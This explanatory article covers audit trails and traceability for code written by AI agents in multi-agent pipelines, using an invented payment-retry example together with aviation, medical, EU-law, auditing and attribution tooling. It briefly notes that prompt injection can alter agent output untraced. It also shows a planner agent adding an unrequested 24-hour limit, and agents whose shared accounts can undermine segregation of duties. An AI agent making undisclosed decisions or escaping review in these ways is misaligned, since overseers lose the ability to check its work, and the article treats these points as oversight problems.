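# Traceability and audit trails for AI-written code in multi-agent pipelines

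## What has to be recorded when agents write the code?

Traceability is the degree to which people can connect a piece of code to the reason it was written, the person or program that wrote it, and the checks done before its release. Teams that build aircraft controls or medical devices have kept records for this purpose for decades, partly because regulators require it. AI agents have made traceability harder. An agent is an AI model that carries out a task over many steps by calling tools such as an editor, a shell (a program that runs typed commands) or a test runner. Companies now use agents to write, test and review code, so there may be no person who wrote a given line or read it closely.

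### How a change reaches the customer

In an invented but ordinary case, an online shop wants its payment service to obey the rule that retrying a payment never creates a second transaction. Networks drop messages, so the service may charge a customer's card without the confirmation ever reaching the customer's phone. The phone then sends the request again, and without a safeguard the service charges the card twice. The common safeguard is a key, a long random number that the phone attaches to the first request and to every repeat of it. The service stores each key with the result of the charge. When a request arrives with a key already in the store, the service returns the old result without charging the card again.

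A programmer who implements the rule edits the source code and saves the changes in a version control system. *About Version Control*, a chapter in the manual for Git, the most widely used such system, explains that a history of changes lets people recover earlier versions, see who last modified something and find out when a fault was introduced. Git stores each saved change, called a commit, as a snapshot of the project with the author's name, the date and a message describing the change.

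The programmer also writes tests, which are small programs that run part of the code and compare the result with the expected one. Tests catch only the problems their author thought to check for. For the payment rule, a test could send the same request twice with the same key and check that only one transaction was made.

The next step is code review, in which someone other than the author reads the change. Google requires it for almost every change and has published a detailed account of its process. The author uploads a snapshot with a description, reviewers comment, and the author revises until a reviewer marks the change "looks good to me". Google requires three kinds of approval: from an engineer who has checked that the code is correct and understandable, from an owner of that part of the codebase, and from someone qualified to judge style in the programming language. One person often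 gives all three. On GitHub, which hosts much of the world's code, reviewers examine a pull request, a bundle of commits that the author asks the team to merge into the shared code.

An automated build pipeline picks up each proposed change, builds the program, runs the tests and scans for known kinds of fault. If everything passes, the pipeline can merge the change and install the new version for customers. Any check that a change must pass along the way is called a gate.

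### Where agents come in

Early AI coding tools did not change this arrangement. In *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, a Harvard study of 718 companies, Chen and Stratton (2026) distinguish assistants, which suggest code while an engineer works, from agents, which complete long and complex tasks semi-autonomously. An agent's model runs inside a harness, the software that gives the model its tools, instructions and permissions and can also record the run. *Agentic process evidence* (Kainan and Hershman, 2026), a proposal from the software-delivery company JFrog for signed records of agent work, lists what a modern harness can capture in a session log: the prompts, the model's written reasoning, its replies, and every tool call with its inputs and results.

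In a multi-agent pipeline, several agents have different roles and pass work to one another. Google has used one to migrate a complex codebase, with separate agents to plan, orchestrate and execute the work, according to Capacity's *Google Cloud declares pilot era over*.

The shop's payment rule might go through such a pipeline as follows. A planner agent reads the requirement, which the shop lists as PAY-31, and splits it into tasks. Its plan adds that the service will keep each key for 24 hours, to save storage. A builder agent writes the code. It considers spotting duplicates by card number and amount, drops the idea because a customer may well buy the same coffee twice, and settles on keys. A tester agent writes tests that send a request, wait for the reply and send the same request again. The tests pass. A reviewer agent reads the change and recommends merging it. The human approver,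 who is the engineer responsible for the payment service, agrees.

The code passes every gate but doesn't meet the requirement. The requirement's "never" has become "not within 24 hours", and no test covers two copies of a request arriving at the same instant.

### What the commit history shows and leaves out

Anyone with access to the repository can see which lines changed, when, and under whose name. The name can be misleading because Git takes it from a setting on the machine, so a commit that an agent makes on an engineer's laptop carries the engineer's name unless the tool changes it. The commit message may also give a reason for the change. Google's guide for its programmers treats the description of a change as a permanent public record of what changed and why. In the payment case, however, the builder wrote the message, so the stated reason is the builder's account of its work.

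Git has no field for the request that started the job, the model and its version, or the tools the agent called. The 24-hour limit appears in the code as a number, but nothing shows whether the shop's managers or the planner chose it. The idea of comparing card numbers and amounts isn't recorded at all. The repository contains the test files, but checking whether the tests ran against this version requires the build server's logs, which a team may keep for only a few months. The review tool contains the engineer's approval, but that gives little indication of how much the engineer read.

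Some of these gaps also matter for security. Kainan and Hershman point out that a malicious tool, an unapproved model or a prompt injection (hostile instructions hidden in text the agent reads) can alter the result without leaving a trace in the list of changed lines.

For most of software's history, such gaps did limited harm because the name on the commit belonged to a colleague. An engineer puzzled by the 24-hour limit could look up who wrote it and ask. In Google's account of code review, reviewers ask why the author did something in a particular way as part of the procedure, and the discussion stays on file. People forget, change jobs, and remember their reasons as better than they were, but even a sparse written record was usually enough to find the person who knew the rest.

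After an agent's session ends, there is nobody to ask why it wrote the code the way it did. Unless someone kept the log, a new session with the same model can only guess at the reasons from the finished code, as any reader could. Rerunning the task won't reliably reproduce the original run either, because the same request can take a different path next time, as Kainan and Hershman note.

Harnesses already keep transcripts that record each step of the work as it happens, which human programmers hardly ever did. Kainan and Hershman see the problem as the missing link between transcript and commit. A log that does not identify the code it led to is weak evidence about that code. Their employer sells tools for managing software releases, and their paper describes a design without reporting it in operation, but this point does not depend on the product.

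### How much code this concerns

AI generates most of the new code at some large companies. In *Cloud Next ‘26*, Google's chief executive, Pichai (2026), wrote that AI generates 75% of all new code at Google, up from 50% the previous autumn, and that engineers approve it. The share was 25% in 2024, according to Semafor's *Google CEO says 75% of company’s new code is AI-generated* (2026). Pichai did not explain how this code is counted, so the figure may include both autocompleted lines and complete changes made by agents.

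Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, has been more exact. Its *When AI builds itself* reports that, as of May 2026, the company can attribute more than 80% of the lines it merges to production to Claude. Anthropic adds that its attribution system has gaps, so even a model's developer cannot always tell which lines the model wrote. Business Standard's *Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs* reported a newer figure from the company's stock-market filing, more than 90% of code contributions in September 2026. Infobae's *Claude escribió más del 90% del código de Anthropic en septiembre* (2026) noted that the filing does not define "contribution", which makes it risky to read the two percentages as a trend.

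Across a broader set of firms, the share looks much smaller. In Chen and Stratton's data, reported in UA.News' *AI agents increased code volume, not software releases*, 95% of companies had introduced coding agents, but agents were responsible for only 10.8% of pull requests in March 2026. This is a share of pull requests, while Anthropic's figure is based on lines of code. Code that an agent wrote but an engineer submitted was probably counted as human work. Nobody has measured the share for the whole industry, as EconoTimes' *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code* (2026) noted. Respondents to a survey by the code-analysis company Sonar estimated from memory that AI had generated or significantly assisted an average of 42% of their 2025 code.

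Agents are also taking over some of the checking. *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code* (Kerner, 2026) reports a survey of 377 engineers and engineering leaders in which 47% said their organisations rely on coding agents to review the code those agents wrote. Only 26% were very confident that they understood AI-generated changes as thoroughly as human-written ones. A vendor of AI review tools sponsored the survey, so the exact percentages need some caution.

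### Provenance, traceability and the audit trail

Provenance is the record of where something came from and what produced it. For the payment code, it would link the commit to the builder's session and list the model version, instructions and tools used in that session.

ISO/IEC/IEEE 12207, the international standard for software life-cycle processes, defines traceability as the "degree to which a relationship can be established" between two or more distinct items, especially where one leads to another, as a requirement leads to a piece of code and then to a test. *From Traceability to Justifiability* (Azarang, 2026) compares this with a stricter definition from a technical report, under which each element of a product must establish its reason for existing. A link from the 24-hour limit to a test that exercises it would count towards traceability under the first definition. The stricter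 definition requires a link from the limit back to something the shop wanted, and PAY-31 contains no such wish.

An audit trail is a time-ordered record from which an outsider can reconstruct who or what did what, when, and on whose authority. Order matters because links alone do not capture it. If the engineer approved the payment change at noon and the builder edited it again at one o'clock, the requirement, code, test and approval could all be correctly linked, but the approval would be for a version that no longer exists. Authority matters because the agent acts for somebody. Under a design principle from NIST, the US standards institute, which Azarang also cites, people should be able to trace security-relevant actions to the entity on whose behalf they occur.

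Provenance and traceability describe what happened, but they don't establish whether the evidence available at the time justified moving from testing to use. Azarang calls this property justifiability, and a check for it can find that a release was not justified. Azarang's paper opens with a real pipeline that had a blocking gate and a set of evaluations, yet approved a release even though the field identifying the evaluated system was empty in all fourteen evidence records. The only remaining identifier was the same for two different releases, so the team had test results but could not show which version they belonged to. The cause was a wiring error that the pipeline's own checks missed. An outside tool found it, and it was fixed within the week.

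Azarang's test checks only whether the records have matching identities and are in the right order, not whether the approver thought about the change. The payment change could pass because its tests ran on the right version and its approval came last, even though a retry after 25 hours would still charge the customer twice. The records provide evidence, but somebody has to judge whether two requests in a row were an adequate test of the word "never".

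### The auditor's questions

Suppose a year later a customer finds the same purchase twice on a bank statement, and an auditor opens the repository. Kainan and Hershman want records to answer five groups of questions: which harness, model, tools and context affected the work; whether the agents followed policy; whether they kept to the task and what new decisions they made; whether they had seen the material they needed; and who owns the result and whether a human reviewed it. The list is weighted towards the agents' conduct, whereas an auditor investigating a double charge would look harder at the tests and the approval.

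| Question about PAY-31 | What the commit history offers |
|---|---|
| Who asked for the rule, and in what words? | A reference to PAY-31, if the message includes one |
| Who or what introduced the 24-hour limit? | The commit that added it and a name, which may be the engineer's |
| Which model, instructions and tools did the builder use? | Usually nothing |
| Which other designs did the builder consider, and why did it drop them? | Nothing, unless the message mentions them |
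| Had the builder read the shop's payment guidelines? | Nothing |
| Did the tester work from the requirement or from the builder's code? | The test files, without their origin |
| Which tests ran, on which version, and with what result? | The test files, without the results |
| Was the reviewer a different model from the builder, and what did it examine? | Usually nothing |
| Which version did the engineer approve, and after reading what? | At most a merge under the engineer's name |
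| Is the code that customers use the code that the engineer approved? | The approved code, with nothing about what runs |

Many of the answers are recorded elsewhere. The request is in the shop's task tracker, the comments are in the review tool, the test results are on the build server, and the agents' steps are in four separate session logs, if the harness kept them. The auditor then has to show that all of these records concern the same change, and few common practices help with that. *Rethinking Software Engineering for Agentic AI Systems* (Alenezi, 2026), a review of 23 studies, describes standards for versioning prompts and for audit-ready development logs as still underdeveloped.

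## What do standards, laws and auditors require the record to show?

Aviation has the strictest rules of the industries that must keep such records, and those rules show most clearly what a complete record contains and what it costs to keep.

### The chain of records in aviation

DO-178C is a guidance document published in 2011 by the standards bodies RTCA and EUROCAE. Aviation authorities, including the FAA in the United States and EASA in the European Union, rely on it when they certify the software on board an aircraft. It sets objectives and lists the records needed to show that they were met, but leaves the working method open. The number of objectives depends on the software's level, which is based on the worst effect a failure could have. The totals below for each level come from Umer (2025), *A Practical Implementation of Customized Scrum-Based Agile Framework in Aerospace Software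 Development*, and the figures for independence come from the annex tables of DO-178C.

| Level | Worst effect of a failure | Objectives | Objectives that need independence | Code coverage the tests must reach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic: many deaths, loss of the aircraft | 71 | 30 | Modified condition/decision |
| B | Hazardous: serious or fatal injuries to a few people | 69 | 18 | Decision |
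| C | Major: crew under heavy strain, possible distress to passengers | 62 | 5 | Statement |
| D | Minor: slightly more work for the crew | 26 | 2 | None |
| E | No effect on safety | 0 | 0 | None |

At Level A, the records must link each system requirement to high-level software requirements, which describe what the software must do. Those must link to low-level requirements, which are detailed enough to code from, and the low-level requirements must link to the source code. Every requirement must also link to its tests and their results. An inspector can then start from a requirement and find its code and tests, or start from a line of code and find the requirement that explains it.

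If the shop's payment rule had to pass at Level A, PAY-31 would be a high-level requirement and the use of stored keys a low-level one. The 24-hour limit would be a problem because nothing in PAY-31 requires it. Code with no requirement behind it counts as a certification finding even if it works (Zietsman, 2026, *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness*). The team could keep the limit only by recording it as a derived requirement, DO-178C's term for one that the designers add themselves. Before the code went live, they would have to defend their reason for the limit, "to save storage", and pass the requirement to the people who assess the safety of the whole system.

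The coverage rule would also expose the 24-hour limit. Modified condition/decision coverage requires tests showing that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself. If the builder agent wrote "the key is known and less than 24 hours old" as one decision, the tests need an unknown key, a known fresh key and a known expired key. The tester agent's two requests supply only the first two. That is enough for decision coverage at Level B, which only requires the decision to come out true once and false once. At Level A, somebody has to write the missing test and therefore decide what should happen after 24 hours.

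The other gap in the shop's tests is that they don't check what happens when two copies of a request arrive at the same instant. Coverage would not reveal this gap, because the fault can occur in code that the tests have already run. DO-178C also requires tests under abnormal conditions, but an engineer still has to think of the condition.

Independence in DO-178C means that someone other than the author of an item checks it. Where this rule applies to tests of low-level requirements, the person who wrote the code may not write the tests. A tool may replace the human checker. The definition was written for people and conventional tools, so it is unclear whether two AI models count as independent of each other.

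Umer describes a company where five to ten developers write Level A flight control software. Another 12 to 20 people handle configuration management, quality assurance, testing and dealings with the certification authority, and five to ten engineers build simulators and test environments. Besides the trace links, a company like this keeps its plans, test procedures and results, problem reports and a history of approved changes with the reason for each. It also keeps an index of the tools and settings needed to rebuild and retest the software years later.

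### Qualify the tool or check what it produces

DO-178C requires a team to qualify a tool if they use it to skip, shorten or automate a required step without verifying its output. A companion document, DO-330, gives the details. The team must produce evidence about the tool itself, and the amount depends on what a fault in the tool could do. A code generator can put an error into the aircraft, so for Level A software it needs the highest of five qualification levels, which is about as demanding as Level A itself. The requirements are much lighter for a checking tool because it can only miss an error.

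Compilers, for example, can introduce errors, but teams seldom qualify them because they test the compiled program anyway.

The same rule applies to a language model that writes code, and qualifying one looks infeasible. At the top qualification level, engineers must be able to trace requirements into the tool's own code, but a model's behaviour comes mostly from training. Zietsman, citing an EASA study, says the link between requirements and implementation in such systems is statistical. The same model can also give different answers to the same input.

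A qualification would not last long either, because suppliers of hosted models often replace them within months. Under DO-330, a changed tool needs an impact analysis and requalification of whatever the change affects. If only the tool's environment changes, the applicant has to show that the new environment is equivalent to the old one.

So the team has to verify the model's code in full, as if a person had written it. It reviews the code against the low-level requirements, traces it, and tests it to the coverage required for its software level, with independent checkers where DO-178C's tables require them. The team may then use any model, and DO-178C does not require it to keep the prompt or the session log. The index for rebuilding the software starts from the source code, so an inspector never needs to regenerate that code from a prompt.

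The rule has a greater effect on the other agents in the pipeline. If the reviewer agent's approval replaces a human review, the agent becomes a verification tool whose output nobody checks, so it must itself be qualified. The same applies to the tester agent unless someone reviews its tests. A person may read the reviewer agent's comments before carrying out the review, but the shop's arrangement, in which three agents do the work and one engineer agrees at the end, would fail several objectives at Level A. A company that moves to AI-written flight code may therefore do less typing but still have to do almost as much checking.

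This reading relies on the existing text because the authorities' recent work on AI covers AI that operates as part of an aviation system, such as a neural network that recognises a runway. EASA's proposal NPA 2025-07 addresses the trustworthiness of such AI, and EUROCAE aims to finish ED-324, its first standard for these systems, in December 2026. Neither sets rules for conventional flight code written by a language model.

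### Cars and medical devices

ISO 26262, the functional safety standard for road vehicles, grades hazards from ASIL A to ASIL D, the most severe, and requires links from safety requirements through design to tests. Its rule for tools is more flexible than aviation's. The team estimates whether a fault in the tool could introduce an error or fail to detect one, and how likely later steps are to catch that error. If later steps are very likely to catch it, the tool needs no qualification. A carmaker can therefore rely on later checks instead of qualifying a language model, but it has to write down why it trusts those checks to catch the model's mistakes.

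IEC 62304 divides medical device software into three classes, from A, where a failure cannot cause unacceptable harm, to C, where it could kill or seriously injure someone. Manufacturers must link system requirements, software requirements, tests and risk control measures. The standard has no counterpart to DO-330. Manufacturers validate their development tools under ISO 13485, a separate quality-management standard.

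IEC 62304 has a category called software of unknown provenance, which includes off-the-shelf components and previously developed software without adequate records of its development. The manufacturer must specify what such software has to do and consider how its failure could cause harm. The category was meant for old and bought-in code, but it would arguably also include a module that an agent wrote without leaving a record and that the manufacturer later reused in another device.

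### Does the EU AI Act require logs of coding agents?

The European Union's AI Act contains a logging duty for high-risk AI systems, and the Act is often said to oblige companies to log their coding agents. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the current text, includes the rule that high-risk systems must be able to record events automatically over their lifetime. The logs should help people notice risks and monitor the system in operation. The provider, meaning the company that puts the system on the market or into service under its own name, must keep the logs it controls for at least six months and the technical documentation for ten years after the system goes on the market.

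None of these duties applies yet. They were due to start in August 2026 for most high-risk uses. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) moved the start to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products, such as medical devices, that certain EU product-safety laws already cover. The start was delayed partly because the technical standards that companies need in order to comply were late.

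Whether the duties will apply to a coding agent is a separate question from whether they will apply to the code it writes. The agent is an AI system, but most AI systems are not high-risk. The high-risk category covers AI that is a regulated product or a safety component of one, subject to further conditions, and AI for the purposes listed in Annex III, which include recruitment, credit scoring and border control but not software development.

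The code itself is usually not an AI system. The Act defines an AI system as one that infers from its input how to generate outputs. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026) explain that many software applications therefore fall outside the Act. The shop's payment service, for example, looks up a key and follows a fixed rule. The definition does not depend on who or what wrote the code.

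Kainan and Hershman also conclude that the logging duties apply to a high-risk system while it operates, and do not automatically apply to a tool that helped build another product. Their reading is more credible because it goes against the interests of their employer, which would gain from a legal duty to keep such logs.

If the agents are building a high-risk AI system, such as one that screens job applicants, the provider has to describe how it developed the system. According to the European Commission's *Annex IV* page, which reproduces the Act's list, the description covers third-party tools where relevant, the main design choices and their rationale, and test reports dated and signed by the responsible persons. A company would probably have to describe its coding agents, and a person would have to sign for the tester agent's results. This description would still be much less detailed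 than a log of every session.

Annex III of the Act also classifies AI systems intended to monitor and evaluate workers' performance as high-risk. If a company bought an AI tool to read session logs and rate its engineers, that tool could be high-risk even though the coding agent is not.

### The Cyber Resilience Act

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act applies to products with digital elements, which means most hardware and software sold in the Union, whoever or whatever wrote the code. It therefore applies to AI-written software more directly than the AI Act does. The shop's phone app is probably such a product, even if customers get it free. The Cyber Resilience Act also covers remote processing that a product needs in order to work, so it may cover the payment service behind the app.

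Manufacturers have had to report actively exploited vulnerabilities and severe incidents since 11 September 2026. According to Kainan and Hershman, the remaining duties start on 11 December 2027. Manufacturers will then have to document the product's components and known vulnerabilities and deal with vulnerabilities throughout the support period. The documentation must include a software bill of materials, a machine-readable list of the product's components.

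If the builder agent adds an outside library to the payment service, the library belongs on that list. A security team can use the list to find every product that contains a faulty library, but the list doesn't show which session added the library, which model chose it or whether anyone reviewed the choice. The Act does not specify a session log that would record these details. It is also a law about security, and the shop's double charge could be an ordinary mistake that no attacker can exploit.

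### How financial auditors weigh evidence

A payment service supplies data for a company's accounts, so the auditors of those accounts may examine how the company changes its software. In the United States, auditors of listed companies follow the standards of the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB). Auditors in many other countries follow the International Standards on Auditing (ISA). Both sets of standards have detailed rules about which evidence auditors can rely on, though neither was written for AI agents.

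Under PCAOB standard AS 1105, evidence is more reliable when it comes from a knowledgeable source outside the company, or when the auditor obtains it directly. Auditors may ask employees about a control, but they can't conclude that it works from the answers alone. ISA 500 is much the same. If the shop's engineer tells an auditor, "I always read the change before I approve it," the auditor still has to look for evidence that supports the statement.

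The auditor often takes a sample from the list of changes made during the year. For each change, the auditor looks for the request, the test results, and evidence that someone other than the author approved the change before it was installed. The company produced these records itself, so the auditor also has to test whether they are accurate and complete. The auditor would have to test session logs in the same way. A thousand logs are weak support for a claim about all agent work unless the company can show that no session is missing.

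The requirement for a different approver comes from segregation of duties, the principle that no one person should be able to write, approve and install a change. It guards against fraud as well as error. An engineer who could do all three might divert payments without anyone else seeing the code.

Agents can undermine this principle while appearing to respect it. If the builder and reviewer agents both run under one engineer's account, and that engineer also approves the result, the record contains two agent names but one person controlled every step. The builder agent's credentials must not allow it to approve or install its own work, and the engineer who directs it should not be the only approver. An auditor would therefore want to see each account's permission settings and the history of changes to them, as well as the approvals.

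AS 1215 and ISA 230 cover the auditor's own files. An experienced auditor with no connection to the audit must be able to understand from the file what work the team did, what it found, and who did and reviewed the work. Under the PCAOB's rules, the audit firm keeps the file for seven years. A spoken explanation may clarify the file but cannot replace missing evidence. If the file has no record of a test, the auditor needs other persuasive evidence that the team carried it out.

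This rule, often shortened to "not documented, not done", is stricter than the rules for the company under audit, though people often apply it to the company as well. An auditor may test a company's control by watching an employee perform it or by repeating it independently. For PAY-31, an auditor could rerun the tests on the approved version and get a useful answer. But watching the engineer review a change today would reveal little about a review from last year. Asking the builder agent would provide even weaker evidence, because a new session has no memory of the old one.

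### What no regime requires

These regimes differ in scope and force, but they focus on the product and the checks on it. Together, they can require a company to show what it set out to build, which version it checked, what the checks found and which person is accountable for the result. None requires the company to keep the session log of an agent that wrote ordinary code, or to link that log to the commit. According to Kainan and Hershman, ISO/IEC 42001, a management standard for organisations that develop or use AI, doesn't require this either.

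The instructions that steer an agent receive little attention either. Zietsman reviewed published rules in nine regulated sectors and found none that required these instructions to state what counts as finished work, how someone will check it and when the instructions expire. Zietsman promotes a framework for writing such instructions, and so has a reason to emphasize the gap. The gap still matters for the shop, because if a standing instruction told the planner agent to save storage wherever possible, it would explain the 24-hour limit better than anything in the commit history.

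The documents that regulators and auditors expect now take little human effort to produce. In *Agile V*, Koch and Wellbrock (2026) ran a pipeline of agents on a test system of about 500 lines. Over two rounds of work, with six human prompts in each, the agents produced a requirements specification, trace links, test logs, reasons for decisions, a risk register and a validation summary. Koch and Wellbrock designed the framework themselves and judged this part of the trial by whether the six kinds of document were present and complete.

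Every requirement passed its tests in the first round. In the second, a checking agent found ten problems, six of them major, including references to outdated interfaces and gaps in input validation. Koch and Wellbrock acknowledge that the first round's tests were narrower, and that the organisation's controls and regulatory setting would determine whether the documents satisfied an auditor. According to Zietsman, DO-178C similarly treats evidence as sufficient only if it demonstrates the property that the applicant cites it for.

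## How is a piece of code linked to its requirement, its author and its tests?

An auditor examining the 24-hour limit in the shop's payment code needs to know which agent session produced it, which requirement it implements and which tests cover it. The link to the session is the newest of the three, and toolmakers are still working out how to preserve it.

### From a line of code to a session

The simplest place to record an agent's part in a commit is the commit message. A trailer is a line at the end of the message that consists of a name, a colon and a value. Some coding agents add a "Co-authored-by" trailer by default, and the shop could add others:

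```
Recognise repeated payment requests by key

Requirement: PAY-31
Agent-Session: builder-118
```

Trailers are free text unless a team enforces a format. *Identity-Attributed Commits* (2026), an Internet-Draft (a proposal that anyone may submit to the internet's standards body), defines a strict grammar for them and adds a signature. But a trailer applies to the whole commit. If the builder agent wrote 60 lines and the engineer changed two of them before committing, the trailer doesn't show which two. Adding a forgotten trailer later also creates a different commit, because Git computes a commit's identifier from its contents, including the message.

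A git note avoids the second problem. It is text that Git stores outside the commit and attaches to the commit's identifier, so a tool can add or change it afterwards. Git AI, an open-source Git extension, uses notes to record who wrote each line. Each time an agent edits a file or runs a shell command, the extension compares the files with their previous state and marks the new lines as the agent's. It attributes lines changed between these agent actions to the engineer. When the engineer commits, the extension combines the marks into one note that lists which session wrote which lines of each file. The note also includes the agent, the model, the human author and the address of the full session, which is stored outside Git.

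If every tool used its own format, an auditor would need a separate reader for each. Cursor's *Agent Trace* (2026), a draft from the company behind an AI code editor, proposes a common format. Version 0.1.0 appeared in January 2026 as a request for comments. A record for the payment code might look like this:

```json
{
  "version": "0.1.0",
  "id": "3f0c7a52-8e1b-4d69-a7c4-5b2e9f10d386",
  "timestamp": "2026-03-02T10:15:00Z",
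  "vcs": {
    "type": "git",
    "revision": "9c4f1e7a2b8d3056e1f4a7c9b2d5e8f0a3b6c1d4"
  },
  "files": [{
    "path": "src/payments/retry.ts",
    "conversations": [{
      "url": "shop-logs:builder-118",
      "contributor": { "type": "ai", "model_id": "examplelab/coder-3" },
      "ranges": [{
        "start_line": 40,
        "end_line": 58,
        "content_hash": "murmur3:5d1c90e7"
      }]
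    }]
  }]
}
```

The `vcs` field identifies the version control system and the commit. Under each file, the record lists the conversations that contributed to it and the ranges of lines that came from each. A contributor can be `human`, `ai`, `mixed` (a person edited the agent's output, or the reverse) or `unknown`. A range can have a different contributor from the rest of its conversation, which is useful when one agent hands a file to another. The content hash is a short fingerprint of the lines in a range, so a tool can find them again if someone moves them to another file. The draft's samples use murmur3, a hash function built for fast lookup that does not protect against forgery.

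Suppose the 24-hour limit was on line 47 when the builder committed it. A later change added twenty lines above it, so the auditor now sees it on line 67. The draft describes a lookup in three steps:

1. Git's blame command shows which commit last changed each line. For line 67 it gives the builder's commit and, on request, the line's old number, 47.
2. The auditor finds the trace record for that commit and file.
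3. The auditor finds the range that contains line 47 and follows its address to the conversation.

In the shop's case this leads to the builder, which didn't make the decision. Its log shows only that the limit arrived with the plan, which came from another session. The draft has an optional list of related resources where a harness could put the planner's session. According to Git AI's *Changelog*, the extension now stores the parent session's identifier when one of Anthropic's Claude agents starts another, so an auditor can reconstruct the whole tree of sessions.

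The same problem can arise within a single session. *Tracybot* (Khval, Albu and colleagues, 2026), a bachelor's thesis from Gothenburg, describes a tool that links code to prompts. Engineers often discuss a change with the agent in planning mode, then switch to building mode with a short approval. Linking the code to only the last prompt would record little more than "go ahead", so the tool stores the planning prompts with the building prompt that follows.

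How far code can be traced depends largely on which fields a tool fills in. The smallest valid record in the Agent Trace draft has one file, a contributor of type `ai` and lines 1 to 50. It has no commit, so the second step fails, and no address for the third step to follow. Because the address is optional and a company can delete the log behind it, the draft doesn't guarantee that code can be traced to its context. Cognition's *Agent Trace* (2026), an announcement by the maker of the coding agent Devin, nevertheless says that a repository with these records can always link back to the context that created it. The draft's formal schema also accepts only two-part version numbers such as 1.0, so its own samples, labelled 0.1.0, would fail validation.

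### What breaks the link

Engineers often tidy their commits before merging them. Squashing combines several commits into one, and rebasing replays commits on top of a newer version of the shared code. Both create commits with new identifiers, but the notes and trace records still refer to the old ones. Git AI detects these operations and rewrites its notes, typically within a tenth of a second, though it lists remaining gaps, such as files renamed with Git's move command. Jujutsu, a newer version control system, gives each change an identifier that survives rebasing, and Agent Trace accepts that identifier. For Git, the Agent Trace draft lets implementers decide how to handle rebases and merges.

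Keeping notes attached to the right code has turned out to be hard. Several teams found that squashed or rebased work had lost its notes or carried the wrong ones. Git AI later rewrote its whole mechanism for carrying notes through these operations, and now tests it with random sequences of them. In repositories that receive about a thousand commits an hour, some users' notes never reached the shared server because too many people were updating notes at once.

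Reformatting causes a different kind of loss, because a formatter, which standardises spacing and line breaks, can change every line of a file without changing what the code does. Blame then points to the formatting commit, and a hash of the exact text no longer matches. Khval and colleagues tried to ignore such changes by scoring how similar the old and new text were. They showed screenshots of the results to 24 people, most of them students. In every example but one, more than 83% agreed with the tool's attribution, but the exception led the team to conclude that no fixed similarity threshold is reliable. In the payment code, for instance, changing the limit from 24 hours to 240 adds only one character, so the two versions would score as very similar even though the new limit is ten times longer.

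A person's edit also hides the agent's part. If the engineer raises the limit to 48 hours, `git blame` shows the engineer's commit, although the builder wrote the rest of the line and the planner had the idea of a limit. Participants in the Tracybot study found a choice between "human" and "AI" too simple for such lines and wanted to see the history instead. The `mixed` label in Agent Trace is more accurate but doesn't show who did what, so the auditor still has to go through the earlier versions.

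Agents can also produce code without opening an editor. A builder might run a command that generates a database script, or write a short program that renames a function in 200 files. A tool that detects only edits would miss those lines. Cursor recommends attributing them to the agent and suggests comparing the files before and after the script runs. Git AI now attributes such lines to the session and the exact command.

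Other failures leave no sign. GitHub's Copilot, OpenAI's Codex and Cursor each renamed their editing tools or added new ones, and Git AI reports that each change silently left AI edits untracked until it issued a fix. In another case, lines between two AI edits had counted as human work. An auditor therefore can't treat a missing record as evidence that a person wrote the code.

### Where the records are kept and who uses them

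The Agent Trace draft defines what a record contains but not where it is stored, so local files, git notes and a database are all acceptable. Two suppliers could both follow the draft and still leave an auditor with no common place to search. If the records are stored in git notes, a copy of the repository may also lack them, because Git doesn't copy notes by default.

The conversation is usually stored in yet another place. Cognition counts this as an advantage, because full conversations are too bulky for a trace record and may contain personal data. Participants in the Tracybot study also worried that years of stored prompts could make a large repository slow to copy. However, a link to a conversation stored elsewhere works only as long as the second system does. Other tools preserve the conversations, and con/serve's *git ai*, a guide that covers research software projects, suggests using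 one of them alongside line-level records.

The draft had well-known supporters from the start. Cognition's list in January 2026 included Cursor, Cloudflare, Vercel, Google's coding agent Jules, Amp and OpenCode. In April the consultancy Thoughtworks (2026) described "early signals of adoption", including support in the agents Cline and OpenCode and an implementation in Git AI. It put the draft in the "Assess" category of its technology survey, which is for things worth exploring. In late November the draft was still a request for comments, at version 0.1.0. Git AI has since become part of OpenAI, whose Codex is one of the agents it tracks. Neither Cursor nor Thoughtworks has said how many repositories contain such records, so the best available evidence of adoption is the list of supporters, which is only weak evidence of use.

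### Can the code's style reveal its author?

If the records are missing, an auditor can't identify the author of a piece of code by asking a model whether it wrote it. In *Style, Not Self*, Barkhordar and Thapa (2026) asked each of five models whether it had written a series of short Python programs, some of which were its own. Balanced accuracy, which averages the success rates on the model's own code and on other code, ranged from 49% to 58%, where guessing scores 50%. GPT-5 never answered "yes" in 1,668 cases.

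When asked to pick their own program from a pair, most of the models tended to pick the longer one. They could also be consistently wrong about other models' code. Given one program by Claude Opus 4.6 and one by a Gemini model, GPT-5.3-Codex correctly identified the Opus program only 7.8% of the time. It may have associated Claude with well-documented code, which a smaller Claude model does write but Opus did not in this test.

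A classifier trained on samples from known authors did much better. Given two programs and two possible authors, it correctly attributed 74% to 100% of the programs, depending on the pair of models. After Barkhordar and Thapa removed comments, type annotations and local variable names, it still scored 93% to 96% on pairs that included GPT-5, but 58% to 83% on the others.

Those conditions are favourable because the programs averaged 7 to 20 lines, nobody had edited them, and the classifier had only two candidates. A company's code may come from dozens of models and people, often within one function, and Khval and colleagues note that style-based methods struggle with such mixtures. Even a correct answer would give the auditor only the model's name, not the session, the prompt or the reason for the 24-hour limit.

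### From code to requirements and design decisions

Teams give each requirement an identifier that stays the same when the wording changes, as the shop did with PAY-31, so that links to the requirement keep working. They repeat the identifier in commit messages, test names and design documents. A search for the identifier then finds everything labeled with it, but misses anything that people forgot to label.

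The identifier is most useful if it stands for a single statement that someone can check. PAY-31 contains at least three, because a repeated request can arrive after the reply, at the same moment as the original, or days later. A traceability matrix is a table that lists each requirement with the design, code and tests linked to it. If the shop splits PAY-31, its matrix looks like this:

| Requirement | Design | Code | Test | Result |
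|---|---|---|---|---|
| PAY-31.1: a repeat after the reply creates no second transaction | Stored key | `retry.ts`, lines 40–58 | Send, wait, send again | Pass |
| PAY-31.2: two simultaneous copies create one transaction | None | None | None | None |
| PAY-31.3: a repeat creates no second transaction, however late it arrives | Stored key, deleted after 24 hours | `retry.ts`, line 47 | None | None |

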